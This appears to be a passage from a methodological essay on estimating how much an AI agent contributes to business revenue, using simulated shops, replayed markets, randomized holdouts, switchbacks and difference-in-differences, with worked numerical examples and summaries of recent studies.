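|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | Follow evidence of demand: $144,069 | Buy in bulk blindly: $65,816 | Buy only the cheapest: $80,433 |
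| Setting prices | Cover all costs and adjust to sales: $144,069 | Sell close to purchase cost: $35,697 | Add an extreme markup: $93,806 |
| Using market news | Check it first: $115,791 | Ignore it: $91,883 | Follow every rumor: $109,183 |
| Handling incidents | Respond to relevant ones: $106,693 | Ignore them: $103,106 | Chase misleading signals: $74,264 |

Selling near cost brought in 573 orders, compared with 48 for the extreme markup, yet left the shop with much less money. An outcome score based on orders would have wrongly ranked selling near cost higher.

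Some sensible habits made little difference. Responding to incidents beat ignoring them in eight of ten seeds, but by only $3,587 on average. A script that favored trusted suppliers did no better than one with no preferences. The tests make it less likely that an agent could get a high score through carelessness or an obvious trick, but they don't show which habits produced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, because scripts ran the shops.

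### Keeping the two runs in step

Two runs with the same random seed can still have different luck, because an ordinary generator produces its numbers in a fixed order and each random event uses the next one. Suppose that in one run the tenth number decides whether a customer buys a lamp. If the agent in the other run first asks a supplier for an extra quote, and the program uses a random number to decide the reply, the customer gets the eleventh number instead and may not buy. The results can then differ for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill.

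Buffalo and colleagues illustrate the fault with a vaccine that doesn't work. The simulation draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine protects them. It never does, but the extra draws change who meets whom and how quickly people recover, so a useless vaccine can appear to alter an epidemic. Averages over many seeds are still correct, but the covariance between paired runs falls, which reduces the precision that pairing was meant to add. The difference between two single runs also no longer meaningfully measures the vaccine's effect.

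Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customer 12, lamp, May 3". Extra events elsewhere then don't change that customer's number. Some events in one shop will still have no match in the other, for example when an advertisement brings in a customer who would never have visited the other shop.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a simulated year of online trading. A fixed formula sets demand from the price, season, day of the week, promotions, news events and the store's reputation. If the formula gives 9.4 units, the program rounds to 9 or 10 using a random number calculated from the seed, the product and the date. It calculates the random numbers for bargaining from the supplier, the product and the number of negotiations so far. One extra negotiation can therefore change later bargaining with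 that supplier over that product, but it doesn't affect any other random numbers. Two runs with the same actions end with exactly the same amount of money.

Because the rules are so regular, an evaluator can calculate a do-nothing baseline by hand. Each merchant starts with ¥100,000 and, after the first week, pays ¥1,000 a day if no store is open. An idle merchant would run out of money in mid-April, and ten days of debt would close the business later that month. Kimi K2.6 finished the year with an average of ¥70,000, which was 30% less than it started with but much better than an idle merchant would have done.

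Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of ¥1,431,425, and Qwen3.5-Plus came last with about ¥1,100. Fan and colleagues conclude that any difference in outcome comes from the agent's policy and not from chance. This goes too far, because a language model's choices still vary by chance even when fixing the market removes most of the market's randomness. In the same simulated year, Qwen3.7-Max finished one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. The suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times also varied between runs, though their prices followed fixed rules.

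### Replaying real prices

An evaluator can also replay a stretch of market history, which avoids having to invent the price movements. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, do this for AI systems that advise investors. They took the daily returns of about 2,000 Chinese funds from February 2021 to January 2026 and created 27 kinds of simulated investor. Each investor goes through the same market with and without the adviser. If g is a measure such as return or largest loss, the adviser's contribution for investor i is

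g(investor i with the adviser) − g(investor i without the adviser)

and the test averages these differences over the investors. A market rally lifts both versions of the investor, so the adviser gets no credit for the rally itself, only for changing how the investor responds to it.

The language models had no advantage over a fixed rule on the resulting score for investment outcomes. DeepSeek V4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 all scored about 64.1, while the rule, which had the same information about each investor, scored 64.85. A script that gave only neutral information scored 60.99. DeepSeek V4 still beat the rule overall, by 63.01 to 61.09, because the total also includes another language model's ratings of the advice.

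The margin also depended on which years the evaluator replayed. DeepSeek V4's total score beat the rule's by 1.0 point in the falling market, 5.9 in the sideways market and 2.3 in the rising one. Pairing removes the market movement that both versions share, but an adviser may still be more useful in some markets than in others.

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) uses the same cancellation within a single date. Some trading agents store lessons from past decisions and credit each lesson with the return of the decisions that used it. *MemTrial* instead writes eight drafts of each day's portfolio, using different combinations of four stored lessons. Each lesson appears in four drafts, and its contribution is the average for those drafts minus the average for the other four.

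Suppose the market rises 3%, the drafts with a certain lesson return 3.1% on average, and the drafts without it return 2.9%. The usual method attributes the full 3.1% to the lesson, but its contribution is 0.2 percentage points. If the market falls 3% and the averages are −2.9% with the lesson and −3.1% without it, the usual method attributes a 2.9% loss to the lesson, although its contribution is still a gain of 0.2 points.

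Real data showed the same pattern. Across four benchmark settings, Wu and colleagues found that the usual credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of a portfolio split equally among all the assets. From that credit, the agents were mostly learning which lessons they had happened to use in good markets. The contributions had a correlation with the portfolio's performance of between −0.07 and 0.04, which is close to zero.

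Removing market drift gives a cleaner measure of the agent's contribution, but often reveals little. On the PortBench benchmark, the lessons had a detectable effect in only two to four of 56 months, about as many as chance would produce. On the InvestorBench benchmark, they had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but their contributions on past days did not predict those on the following days.

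Both tests, like backtests of trading agents in general, assume that the agent is too small to move prices. This is reasonable for a household buying into a large fund. It is less reasonable for an agent trading billions, or for thousands of copies of one agent that all sell on the same morning, because the recorded prices do not include the effect of their orders.

### Can simulated customers stand in for real ones?

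A replay measures an agent's contribution inside the simulator, which may differ from its real contribution. The prices in Gong and colleagues' test are real, but language models play the investors. Gong and colleagues tuned the simulation to data from 7,199 real users, and it scored 0.884 out of 1 for realism. That score covers how risky the investors' portfolios are, how they buy and sell when the market moves, and how natural they sound. The adviser's measured contribution depends on how readily the simulated investors follow its advice, and the score doesn't cover whether real people would follow it as readily.

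*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) checked simulated responses against real ones. It used 67 past comparisons in which a large online retailer had shown different versions of marketing material to randomly chosen customers and counted the clicks. For each comparison, a language model simulated 1,000 of the customers who had taken part, and each simulated customer saw both versions.

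The simulation picked the same winner as the real experiment in 70% of cases, with a standard error of six percentage points. Always guessing that the new version would win was right 57% of the time. The real results were so noisy that repeating the real experiment would have produced the same winner only 69% of the time. The simulated customers also tended to prefer the new version, which raised their agreement with the mostly positive real results. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation could tell good changes from bad ones.

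The simulation was worse at judging the size of effects. Its average error was several times as large as the typical real effect, because the simulated customers reacted too strongly. On 16 of the experiments, Hut and Masoero corrected the simulation using the same customers' real behavior from before the test, which cut the squared error about 77-fold. An evaluator without data from real customers could not make that correction.

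Showing both versions to each simulated customer, a form of pairing, reduced the standard errors by a factor of 2.4, about as much as using six times as many customers would have. But the share of correctly identified winners rose only from 65% to 70%, and the simulated effects were still too large. Pairing makes the estimate of the simulated difference more precise, whether or not that difference is close to the real one.

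The test covered only clicks on marketing material, and its customers were language models. The shops in *Business Arena* and *E-Commerce Bench* get most of their demand from formulas based on trade data. Those formulas may be wrong in different ways, but the risk is similar: if simulated buyers respond too strongly to discounts, an agent that discounts heavily will get too much credit, even when the baseline ran in the same world.

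## What does random assignment settle in a live market?

Nobody can replay a live market, but an evaluator with many customers or many businesses can draw lots, give the agent to some of them and use the rest as comparison units. Both groups then go through the same season and the same economy, and only chance decides who gets the agent. The difference between the groups has two parts:

average outcome with the agent − average outcome without it = average contribution + [average Y(0) in the agent's group − average Y(0) in the other group]

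The part in brackets is leftover drift. Because every unit has the same chance of getting the agent, this drift averages zero over all the assignments that could have happened, which statisticians call being equal in expectation. This holds even for causes of drift that the evaluator doesn't know about, which careful adjustment can't guarantee.

The bracket can still be large in the one draw that happens. Suppose that four shops, A, B, C and D, would have grown by $0, $4,000, $8,000 and $20,000 in a month without an agent, and that the agent adds $5,000 to any shop it runs. There are six ways to give the agent to two of them.

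| Shops with the agent | Their average growth | Average growth of the others | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $7,000 | $14,000 | −$7,000 |
| A and C | $9,000 | $12,000 | −$3,000 |
| A and D | $15,000 | $6,000 | +$9,000 |
| B and C | $11,000 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |
| B and D | $17,000 | $4,000 | +$13,000 |
| C and D | $19,000 | $2,000 | +$17,000 |

The six estimates average exactly $5,000, but no single estimate equals $5,000, and two make a useful agent look harmful. With four shops, random assignment removes the bias but hardly any of the noise. Larger groups narrow the range of estimates, though slowly when revenue is erratic.

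### Holding out customers

When an agent deals with customers one at a time, the evaluator can keep it away from some of them. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, did this on 100 websites with Javo, a sales agent that chats with visitors and can fill a cart or start a booking by itself. Such a customer-level holdout has three steps:

1. A program turns each visitor's identifier into a number that decides the group. The number never changes, so a visitor who returns a week later finds the same version of the site.
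2. The site records what each group spends, including visitors who never open the chat.
3. The evaluator divides each group's revenue by the number of visitors assigned to it, and compares the results.

An "intention-to-treat" analysis compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the agent. This matters here because only 8% of the visitors offered Javo wrote to it, and people who start a chat are often about to buy anyway. In planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that about 2% of all visitors would buy, but 8% to 10% of those who chatted. Comparing chatters with everyone else would therefore credit the agent with many sales it didn't cause.

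On most of the sites, 20% of visitors got no agent, 40% got Javo and 40% got an agent built on GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. The trial ran from May to September 2026. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, visitors offered Javo spent 10.0% more than visitors offered no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%) and 16.9% more than visitors offered the GPT-5.2 agent. Together, these figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent lowered spending by about 6% compared with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), although the estimate is uncertain enough that it may not have lowered spending at all. Comparing only the two agents would have shown that Javo did better, but not that the GPT-5.2 agent may have been worse than no agent.

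The design is good, but the 10% estimate deserves less trust than its interval suggests. Tannenbaum heads the company that sells Javo and does not claim to have registered the trial in advance. The plan was to subtract refunds up to October 30, but the results came out before then. The margin for calling Javo no worse than human sales staff was 10% in the plan but 7% in the results. Two ways of averaging the sites, one of them weighted by visitors, gave the same estimate and interval to a tenth of a point, which would be unlikely.

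Effects can also carry over from one trial to the next. A visitor who learned to trust the chat last month may buy more this month, whichever group the new lottery puts her in. The evaluator can reduce this problem with a washout period, which means waiting for old effects to fade or discarding the results from the days when they are still present. Tannenbaum admitted only sites without an AI sales agent and recorded two months of visits before switching the agents on. Tannenbaum also used those months to test the lottery, since the groups should not differ before there is an agent. The assignment and record-keeping passed at 98 of the 100 sites.

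A washout period can't prevent one group from affecting the other during the trial, as when a hotel room sold to one group is no longer available to the other.

### Seven experiments on one retail platform

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of customer-level experiments with generative AI in selling, seven in all, run on an unnamed cross-border retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Each added AI to one part of the business and kept prices and everything else unchanged. Six experiments randomized consumers, and the one on Google ads randomized products. The table shows the five with detailed sales data. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

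| What the AI did | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 consumers | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Refined search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1,849,382 consumers | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Wrote product descriptions | The human-written description, if any | 4,772,937 consumers | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.7% |
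| Wrote push messages to phones | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 consumers | +1.6% | −5% to +8% |
| Rewrote titles for Google ads | The sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products | −4.5% | −12% to +3% |

The last two are null results, which means the data can't distinguish the effect from zero, not that there was no effect. The push-message experiment included 13.7 million people, but its result is still compatible with an 8% gain, because only about one person in 600 bought anything on the day analyzed and a few large orders could move the total. The share of people who bought did rise detectably, by 3.0%.

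For the other two experiments, the platform supplied only its own summaries, without significance tests. AI help with disputed card payments raised the success rate by 15%, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

The 16.3% gain is large partly because the control group got so little service. In further experiments, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. A chatbot that could hand over to a person raised sales by 25% compared with no service, but by only 11.5% compared with human staff alone, and the evidence for the 11.5% is weak. Randomization removes drift from each of these comparisons, but the measured effect still depends on the baseline. The 16.3% also applies only to consumers who asked a question before buying, a small and unusually interested part of the platform's customers.

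In four of the five experiments, everyone assigned to the AI got it, so the effect of assignment is also the effect of use. In the push message experiment, only about 40% of the treatment group received a message written by AI, and the 1.6% effect is an average over everyone assigned. Dividing it by 0.4 gives 4% for those who received an AI message, but the result is still null, and the calculation is valid only if the platform picked the recipients at random, which Fang and colleagues assume.

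They also put the combined gains at $4.63 to $5.18 per consumer per year. This total leaves out the Google ads experiment, which had a negative estimate, and assumes that a typical consumer consults the chatbot every two months. It counts sales, not profit, so it's best read as a rough upper figure. The tools are also two to three years old, and each did one job that managers had chosen for it rather than running a business.

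### Workers, regions and whole businesses

When effects reach beyond a single customer, the evaluator has to randomize larger units. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that resolved routine customer-service chats on its own while a human worker watched and stepped in when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to continue without it.

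Chats got shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kind of chat that the agent handled. The workers' other chats benefited because the workers could give them more attention. If Alibaba had randomized chats instead of workers, some of that benefit would have gone to the comparison chats, and the agent would have looked worse than it was. Overall, Wang and colleagues found faster service and no material change in quality, but they did not measure revenue.

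Regions are the natural unit to randomize when an agent buys television advertising, sets local prices or decides what each warehouse stocks. The evaluator assigns regions at random and compares their total sales, including sales to people who never noticed a change. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) mention in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* that Blake, Nosko and Tadelis randomized 210 media markets in their 2015 study of online search advertising. Randomizing 210 regions is more likely to produce unbalanced groups than randomizing millions of customers, because there are far fewer regions and one factory closure can change a whole region's sales.

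Advertising also affects sales after a campaign ends. Someone who saw an advertisement in March may buy in April, so a region's sales can still reflect the agent's work just after the agent is removed. If regions swap roles halfway through the test, the evaluator should discard the first weeks after the swap. This washout period doesn't prevent spillover between regions, such as when a shopper drives across the border to a cheaper branch.

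If advice or decisions affect everything a firm does, random assignment has to be by firm. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which a random group got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. The owners asked it questions and decided for themselves what to do with the answers, so the experiment tested the effect of offering advice, not of putting an agent in charge.

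The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

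Performance before the trial defined the two groups, so assignment is still random within each one. Each group's estimate is noisier than the full sample's because the group is smaller. An owner deciding whether to use such an adviser would learn more from the two separate estimates than from the average, but she can't learn from the trial what the adviser would do for her own shop.

Owners keep what they learn from an adviser, so taking the adviser away for a month would not restore the old business. A trial of this kind therefore shouldn't move firms from the adviser back to the comparison group. Lessons can also spread if owners talk to each other.

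### Turning the agent on and off

An evaluator with only one shop can draw lots among periods of time. In a switchback, the shop alternates between the agent and the baseline, and a random draw decides which comes when. Four steps are enough:

1. Divide the trial into blocks, such as weeks.
2. Pair neighboring blocks, and toss a coin to decide which one of each pair the agent runs.
3. Drop the start of each block as a washout.
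4. Average the differences within the pairs.

Pairing neighboring weeks keeps most seasonal variation out of the comparison, because demand is similar in both. Within each pair, a coin flip decides which week the agent runs. If the agent always ran the later week, its measured effect in a growing shop would include a week of the shop's underlying growth.

The danger is that the agent's work today affects sales tomorrow. Suppose each day under the agent adds $600 in sales that day and $400 the next, when some customers come back to buy. An agent that ran the shop permanently would add $1,000 a day. For simplicity, assume the agent and the owner alternate days.

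| Schedule | Extra sales per agent day | Extra sales per owner day | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate days | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Alternate weeks | $943 | $57 | $886 |
| Alternate weeks, first day of each dropped | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Alternating days makes the agent look only a fifth as useful as it is, because the owner's days include sales that the agent started. A one-day washout removes this error in this example but discards a seventh of the data. In a real shop, nobody knows how long the effects last, but an evaluator can drop more days and see whether the estimate keeps changing. If it does, either the washout is still too short or something else in the shop changes within the week.

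The comparison can also overstate the agent's effect. If a discount in the agent's week leads people to buy on Sunday what they would have bought on Monday, those sales move from the owner's week to the agent's. The difference between the two weeks then counts each shifted sale twice, although the shop has sold nothing extra.

Switchbacks suit actions whose effects fade, such as advertising bids or daily prices. They work poorly for judging an agent that repairs a billing fault, signs a yearlong supplier contract or builds a mailing list. The repair, for example, still works during the weeks when the owner runs the shop, so those weeks don't show how the shop would do without the agent, no matter how long the washout is.

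### What if the agent runs the whole company?

The more an agent controls, the less an evaluator can randomize. An agent that chooses a company's products, suppliers and brand affects every customer, so no group of customers can serve as a holdout. The evaluator could still randomize single decisions, such as which visitors see a new price. But adding up the results would leave out the effect of choosing what to sell, which may matter more than all the tested decisions combined.

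The solution is to randomize one level up. An owner of 40 shops can pick 20 at random for the agent to run. A company with separate regional operations can randomly assign some regions to the agent, provided it makes all the important decisions there.

Owners who eventually want the agent in every shop can randomize start dates instead. With 12 shops, one shop hands over to the agent each month, in an order decided by lot. After six months, six shops have the agent and six are still waiting, and the waiting shops show how the market changed. The last shop to start has no waiting shops to be compared with. Because no shop goes back, permanent changes don't distort the comparison. Owners who know their date may put off orders or repairs until the agent arrives, so it's better to announce each date late or to drop the weeks just before it from the analysis.

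Choosing the agent's start date at random is somewhat useful even with a single company. Suppose the owner lists 20 possible start weeks and draws one at random. The evaluator then calculates the jump in revenue at each of the 20. If the agent has no effect, the drawn week has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest jump. So if that week does show the largest jump, it is fair evidence that the agent had an effect. The size of the jump is a poor estimate of the size of the effect, because part of the jump may still be drift.

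Random assignment answers the objection in principle, but it requires someone who controls enough companies and is willing to assign them at random. The result is also an average over those companies. A founder with one company and one agent will usually need another method.

### How far off are the methods that do without a lottery?

An evaluator can test those methods on a finished experiment by setting aside its control group, estimating the effect with one of them and comparing that estimate with the experimental result. LaLonde (1986) did this in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* for a 1970s American program that gave disadvantaged workers a job and counseling for up to 18 months and chose its participants by lot from qualified applicants.

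In the experiment, the program raised annual earnings by an estimated $851 for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars. Women in the program earned $3,775 more in 1979 than in 1975, but women randomly assigned to the control group also earned $2,942 more, which measures the drift. A before-after comparison of the women in the program would have given over four times the real effect. People entered the program at a low point in their lives, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. A struggling shop that brings in an AI agent might also have recovered somewhat without the agent.

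LaLonde then replaced the control groups with people from two national surveys and adjusted for differences such as age, schooling and race. For men, one survey gave an effect of −$8,067 after those adjustments, and −$1,228 after also adjusting for earlier earnings and everything else on record. For women, the corresponding estimates from the same survey were −$2,143 and +$2,097. The experimental estimates have standard errors of $307 for women and $476 for men, which are far too small to explain errors of several thousand dollars.

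Checking the comparison group against past data was not enough to rule out error. Estimates based on one group of women were about $2,100 too high, even though the group closely resembled the participants in background and earlier earnings and the estimates hardly changed from one method to another. A researcher without the experiment would have had no reason to doubt them.

Nonexperimental methods have improved since, and Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that they can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results. In their reanalysis of the job-training data, modern methods agreed once the comparison was limited to people similar enough to the participants. But most of the methods failed a placebo test, in which the researcher estimates the program's "effect" on earnings from before it began. The true effect is zero, so any other estimate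 means the groups already differed. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence if they all rely on the same unsuitable comparison group.

Advertising is closer to an agent's work, and the errors there are just as striking. Facebook can run a campaign as an experiment by withholding the ads from a random control group. Without that group, an advertiser has to compare users who saw the ads with users who didn't. The two groups differ because Facebook's system shows ads more often to people it predicts will respond, and because people who spend more time online see more ads and also tend to buy more.

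*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in automated marketing, where a system that targets likely buyers spends money on people who would have bought anyway. The paper's own system, at LinkedIn, instead targets people whose behavior it predicts the marketing will change. In a randomized test, it raised the main measure of long-term value by 7.20%. If the system had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 4% of the time.

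Across 15 Facebook campaigns, Gordon and colleagues found that every non-experimental method they tried was off by a factor of three in half of the studies, usually because it overestimated the ads' effect. *Close Enough?*, a later study by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), tested two non-experimental methods on 663 experiments, using over 5,000 facts about each user. Matching compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the ad and who buys, and estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained.

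The table gives the median lift. Lift is the number of extra actions the ads caused, as a percentage of the actions the same users would have taken without the ads.

| Type of action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

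For late actions such as purchases, the median gap between double machine learning estimates and the experimental results was 57 percentage points, over ten times the median lift. Both methods usually did better than a plain comparison of users who saw the ad with users who didn't, but not by enough to be reliable. They did worst with ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. An agent that writes to a shop's past customers also targets such people, and it picks those most likely to come back without its message.

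Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. To correct for the selection, they would need a record of every auction that decided who saw which ad, and advertising platforms typically don't keep one. An AI agent may leave a fuller record of how it chose its customers, but a single shop has far fewer than 5,000 facts about each of them.

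## How does difference-in-differences remove a shared trend?

An owner who hands her only shop to an agent has no control group, but she can compare it with other shops over the same months. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the agent's shop and subtracts the change in comparison shops that had no agent. The shops can differ in size because the method compares changes, not levels. But the agent's shop wasn't chosen at random, so the evaluator has to assume that, without the agent, it would have changed by the same amount as the others.

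### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier shop example finds three similar shops that never had an agent. Revenues are in thousands of dollars, and the agent starts in month 4.

| Shop | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Change, month 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shop | 90 | 94 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| A | 70 | 80 | 90 | 112 | +22 |
| B | 110 | 108 | 110 | 124 | +14 |
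| C | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| Average of A, B and C | 80 | 83 | 87 | 99 | +12 |

The comparison shops gained $12,000 on average, so the estimated contribution is 30 − 12 = 18, or $18,000. The implied counterfactual is $112,000.

To see why the subtraction works, write Y₁ and Y₂ for revenue before and after the start date. As before, the change in the agent's shop is drift, Y₂(0) − Y₁(0), plus contribution, Y₂(1) − Y₂(0). The change in the comparison shops is all drift. Subtracting one from the other leaves

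estimate = contribution + (drift of the agent's shop − drift of the comparison shops)

The part in brackets disappears if the two drifts are equal on average. This is the parallel trends assumption, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | agent] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | no agent]

where E is the average over a group. Nobody can check it directly, because the left side includes the counterfactual.

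The assumption holds, for example, if revenue without an agent is a simple sum:

Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the usual level of shop i, φₜ is the effect of month t on every shop, and εᵢₜ is chance, which averages zero in both groups. Leaving chance aside, the two changes are

agent's shop: (α + φ₂ + contribution) − (α + φ₁) = φ₂ − φ₁ + contribution

comparison shops: (α′ + φ₂) − (α′ + φ₁) = φ₂ − φ₁

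The first subtraction removes the shop's usual level, and the second removes the shared trend, φ₂ − φ₁. A permanently better location therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but a new bus stop that opens outside the agent's shop in month 4 does bias it, because it affects only that shop.

The derivation also assumes that the agent had no effect before it started. If the owner stopped ordering stock in month 3 because the agent was coming, revenue that month was too low, so the estimate is too high.

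With many shops and months, evaluators usually get the estimate from a regression with an effect for each unit and each period:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 when shop i has the agent in month t and 0 otherwise, and β is the estimated contribution. β is exactly 18 with months 3 and 4 alone, but 19.7 with all four months, because the regression then compares month 4 with the average of the three earlier months. If the trends had been perfectly parallel, adding months 1 and 2 would not have changed the estimate.

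### Dollars or percentages?

The comparison shops' average revenue rose by 13.8%. If we assume that the agent's shop would also have grown by 13.8% without the agent, rather than by $12,000, its revenue would have reached about $113,800, and the estimate of the agent's contribution falls to about $16,200.

The two estimates differ because the shops started from different levels. In month 3, the agent's shop took in $13,000 more than the comparison average, and 13.8% of that is the $1,800 difference between the estimates. If the comparison shops had also averaged $100,000, both calculations would give $18,000.

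Parallel trends can hold in dollars and fail in percentages, or the reverse. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds under every such change of scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes. The share of shops below any given revenue would have to change by the same amount in both groups, which is unlikely with only four shops.

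The evaluator should choose the scale based on what caused the drift. Percentages suit a holiday season that brings every shop 14% more customers, while dollars suit a city voucher scheme worth the same sum to each shop. Seasons and booms seem more common than flat sums, so I would start with percentages for most shops and report both.

### Was the shop already growing faster?

Before the agent arrived, its shop had grown from $90,000 to $100,000 while the comparison average had grown from $80,000 to $87,000. These trends were not parallel, so they probably would not have been parallel in month 4 without the agent. Growth also differed in percentage terms, at 11.1% for the agent's shop and 8.8% for the others.

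An event study plots the gap between the two groups in each period, relative to the gap in the last period before the start. Under parallel trends, the values before the start should be close to zero. Here the gap was $10,000, $11,000 and $13,000 before the start and $31,000 after it, so the plotted values are −$3,000, −$2,000, $0 and +$18,000. The gap was already widening before the agent started. If it would have widened by another $2,000 without the agent, the agent's contribution is $16,000.

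Businesses that buy AI tools often follow a different trend from those that don't. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large firms, some of which bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot after its business version came out in January 2023. The eventual buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and cut back sharply in 2022. Comparing them with the other firms before and after November 2022 gives a 10.1% fall in technical hiring but a 6.7% rise in technical headcount. These figures suggest opposite effects of AI on jobs, but the earlier hiring boom distorts both.

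To fix this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of GitHub's scheduled reviews of customer contracts, which affected when firms bought Copilot but had nothing to do with the firms' prospects. GitHub had set the dates before Copilot's launch. Buying a new product is easier at a review, so they compared firms with early reviews to firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Among firms that bought Copilot because of the review, quarterly hiring fell by an estimated 29%, with no detectable change in headcount.

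Reviews held before the launch had no effect on technical hiring, which makes it less likely that reviews coincide with budget cuts. An evaluator could study revenue instead of hiring in the same way if a contract date determines when each business gets its agent.

### Agents hired after a bad month

Owners may also hire an agent because something has just gone wrong. Suppose a shop that usually takes in $100,000 a month takes in only $80,000 because a delivery went missing, and the owner hires an agent. The next month, deliveries are back to normal, the market adds $5,000 to every shop's revenue, and the shop takes in $105,000. The agent contributed nothing, but the difference-in-differences estimate of its contribution is ($105,000 − $80,000) − $5,000 = $20,000.

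Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in the 1970s that people's earnings tended to fall just before they entered job training. An event study with enough earlier months will show the dip as a sudden drop before the start date. Using the normal month as the baseline then gives (105 − 100) − 5 = 0, which is correct here. But if the shop had lost those customers for good, it would have taken in only $85,000 without the agent, and the agent's contribution would be $20,000. The evaluator therefore has to find out why the month was bad before choosing a baseline.

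### When shops start at different times

An owner with several shops may hand them over to AI agents one at a time. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) calls this staggered treatment adoption, and counts a unit as treated from its start date onward, even if the treatment ends and only its effects last. A shop whose agent built a mailing list and then left would still count as treated.

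The ordinary regression can give a wrong estimate when start dates are staggered. Suppose there is no market drift, and an agent adds $10,000 in its first month and $40,000 in its second, as its mailing list grows. Revenues are again in thousands of dollars.

| Shop | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with the agent from month 2 | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| Late, with the agent from month 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

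The agent raised revenue every time, by an average of $20,000, but the regression with shop and month effects gives −$5,000, which is the average of two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, Early gained $10,000 and Late gained nothing, a difference of +$10,000. Between months 2 and 3, Late gained $10,000 and Early gained $30,000, a difference of −$20,000. The second comparison uses Early as the comparison shop although it already has the agent, so the regression counts the growth in the agent's contribution there as drift.

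Roth and colleagues credit Andrew Goodman-Bacon with showing in 2021 that the regression is a weighted average of such pairs. The name for the bad ones is "forbidden comparisons". Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's estimator, from the same year, leaves them out. For shops that start in month g, the contribution in month t is

(their average change from month g − 1 to t) − (the average change over the same months in shops that have not started by month t)

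The evaluator then averages these figures using weights she chooses. If a third shop never gets the agent and stays at 100, the method correctly finds contributions of 10 and 40 for Early and 10 for Late. Without that third shop, it can find only Early's contribution of 10, because by month 3 there is no shop without the agent left to compare with.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies this estimator to AI coding tools at a company with a "2x" mandate. In early 2026, output rose steeply both among developers who used the tools and among those who had not yet started. Comparing users only with developers who had not yet started attributes that shared rise to the time period rather than to AI. The paper's baseline model, which controls for the mandate differently, still links adoption to about 42% more proposed code changes per developer per month.

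### How much does a flat past prove?

Many researchers test whether the earlier values in an event study differ significantly from zero, and go ahead if they don't. But noisy data can hide a trend large enough to seriously bias the estimate. Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, found 70 economics papers with event-study plots and recreated the conditions of the 12 that had usable data and met his other criteria. He then added a steady difference in trends that the usual test would miss half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

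Suppose there is one period before the reference period and one after it, with equal noise in both and no true effect. A steady trend moves the gap by the same amount before and after the reference period. If the test misses the trend half the time, the later estimate will also look significant half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

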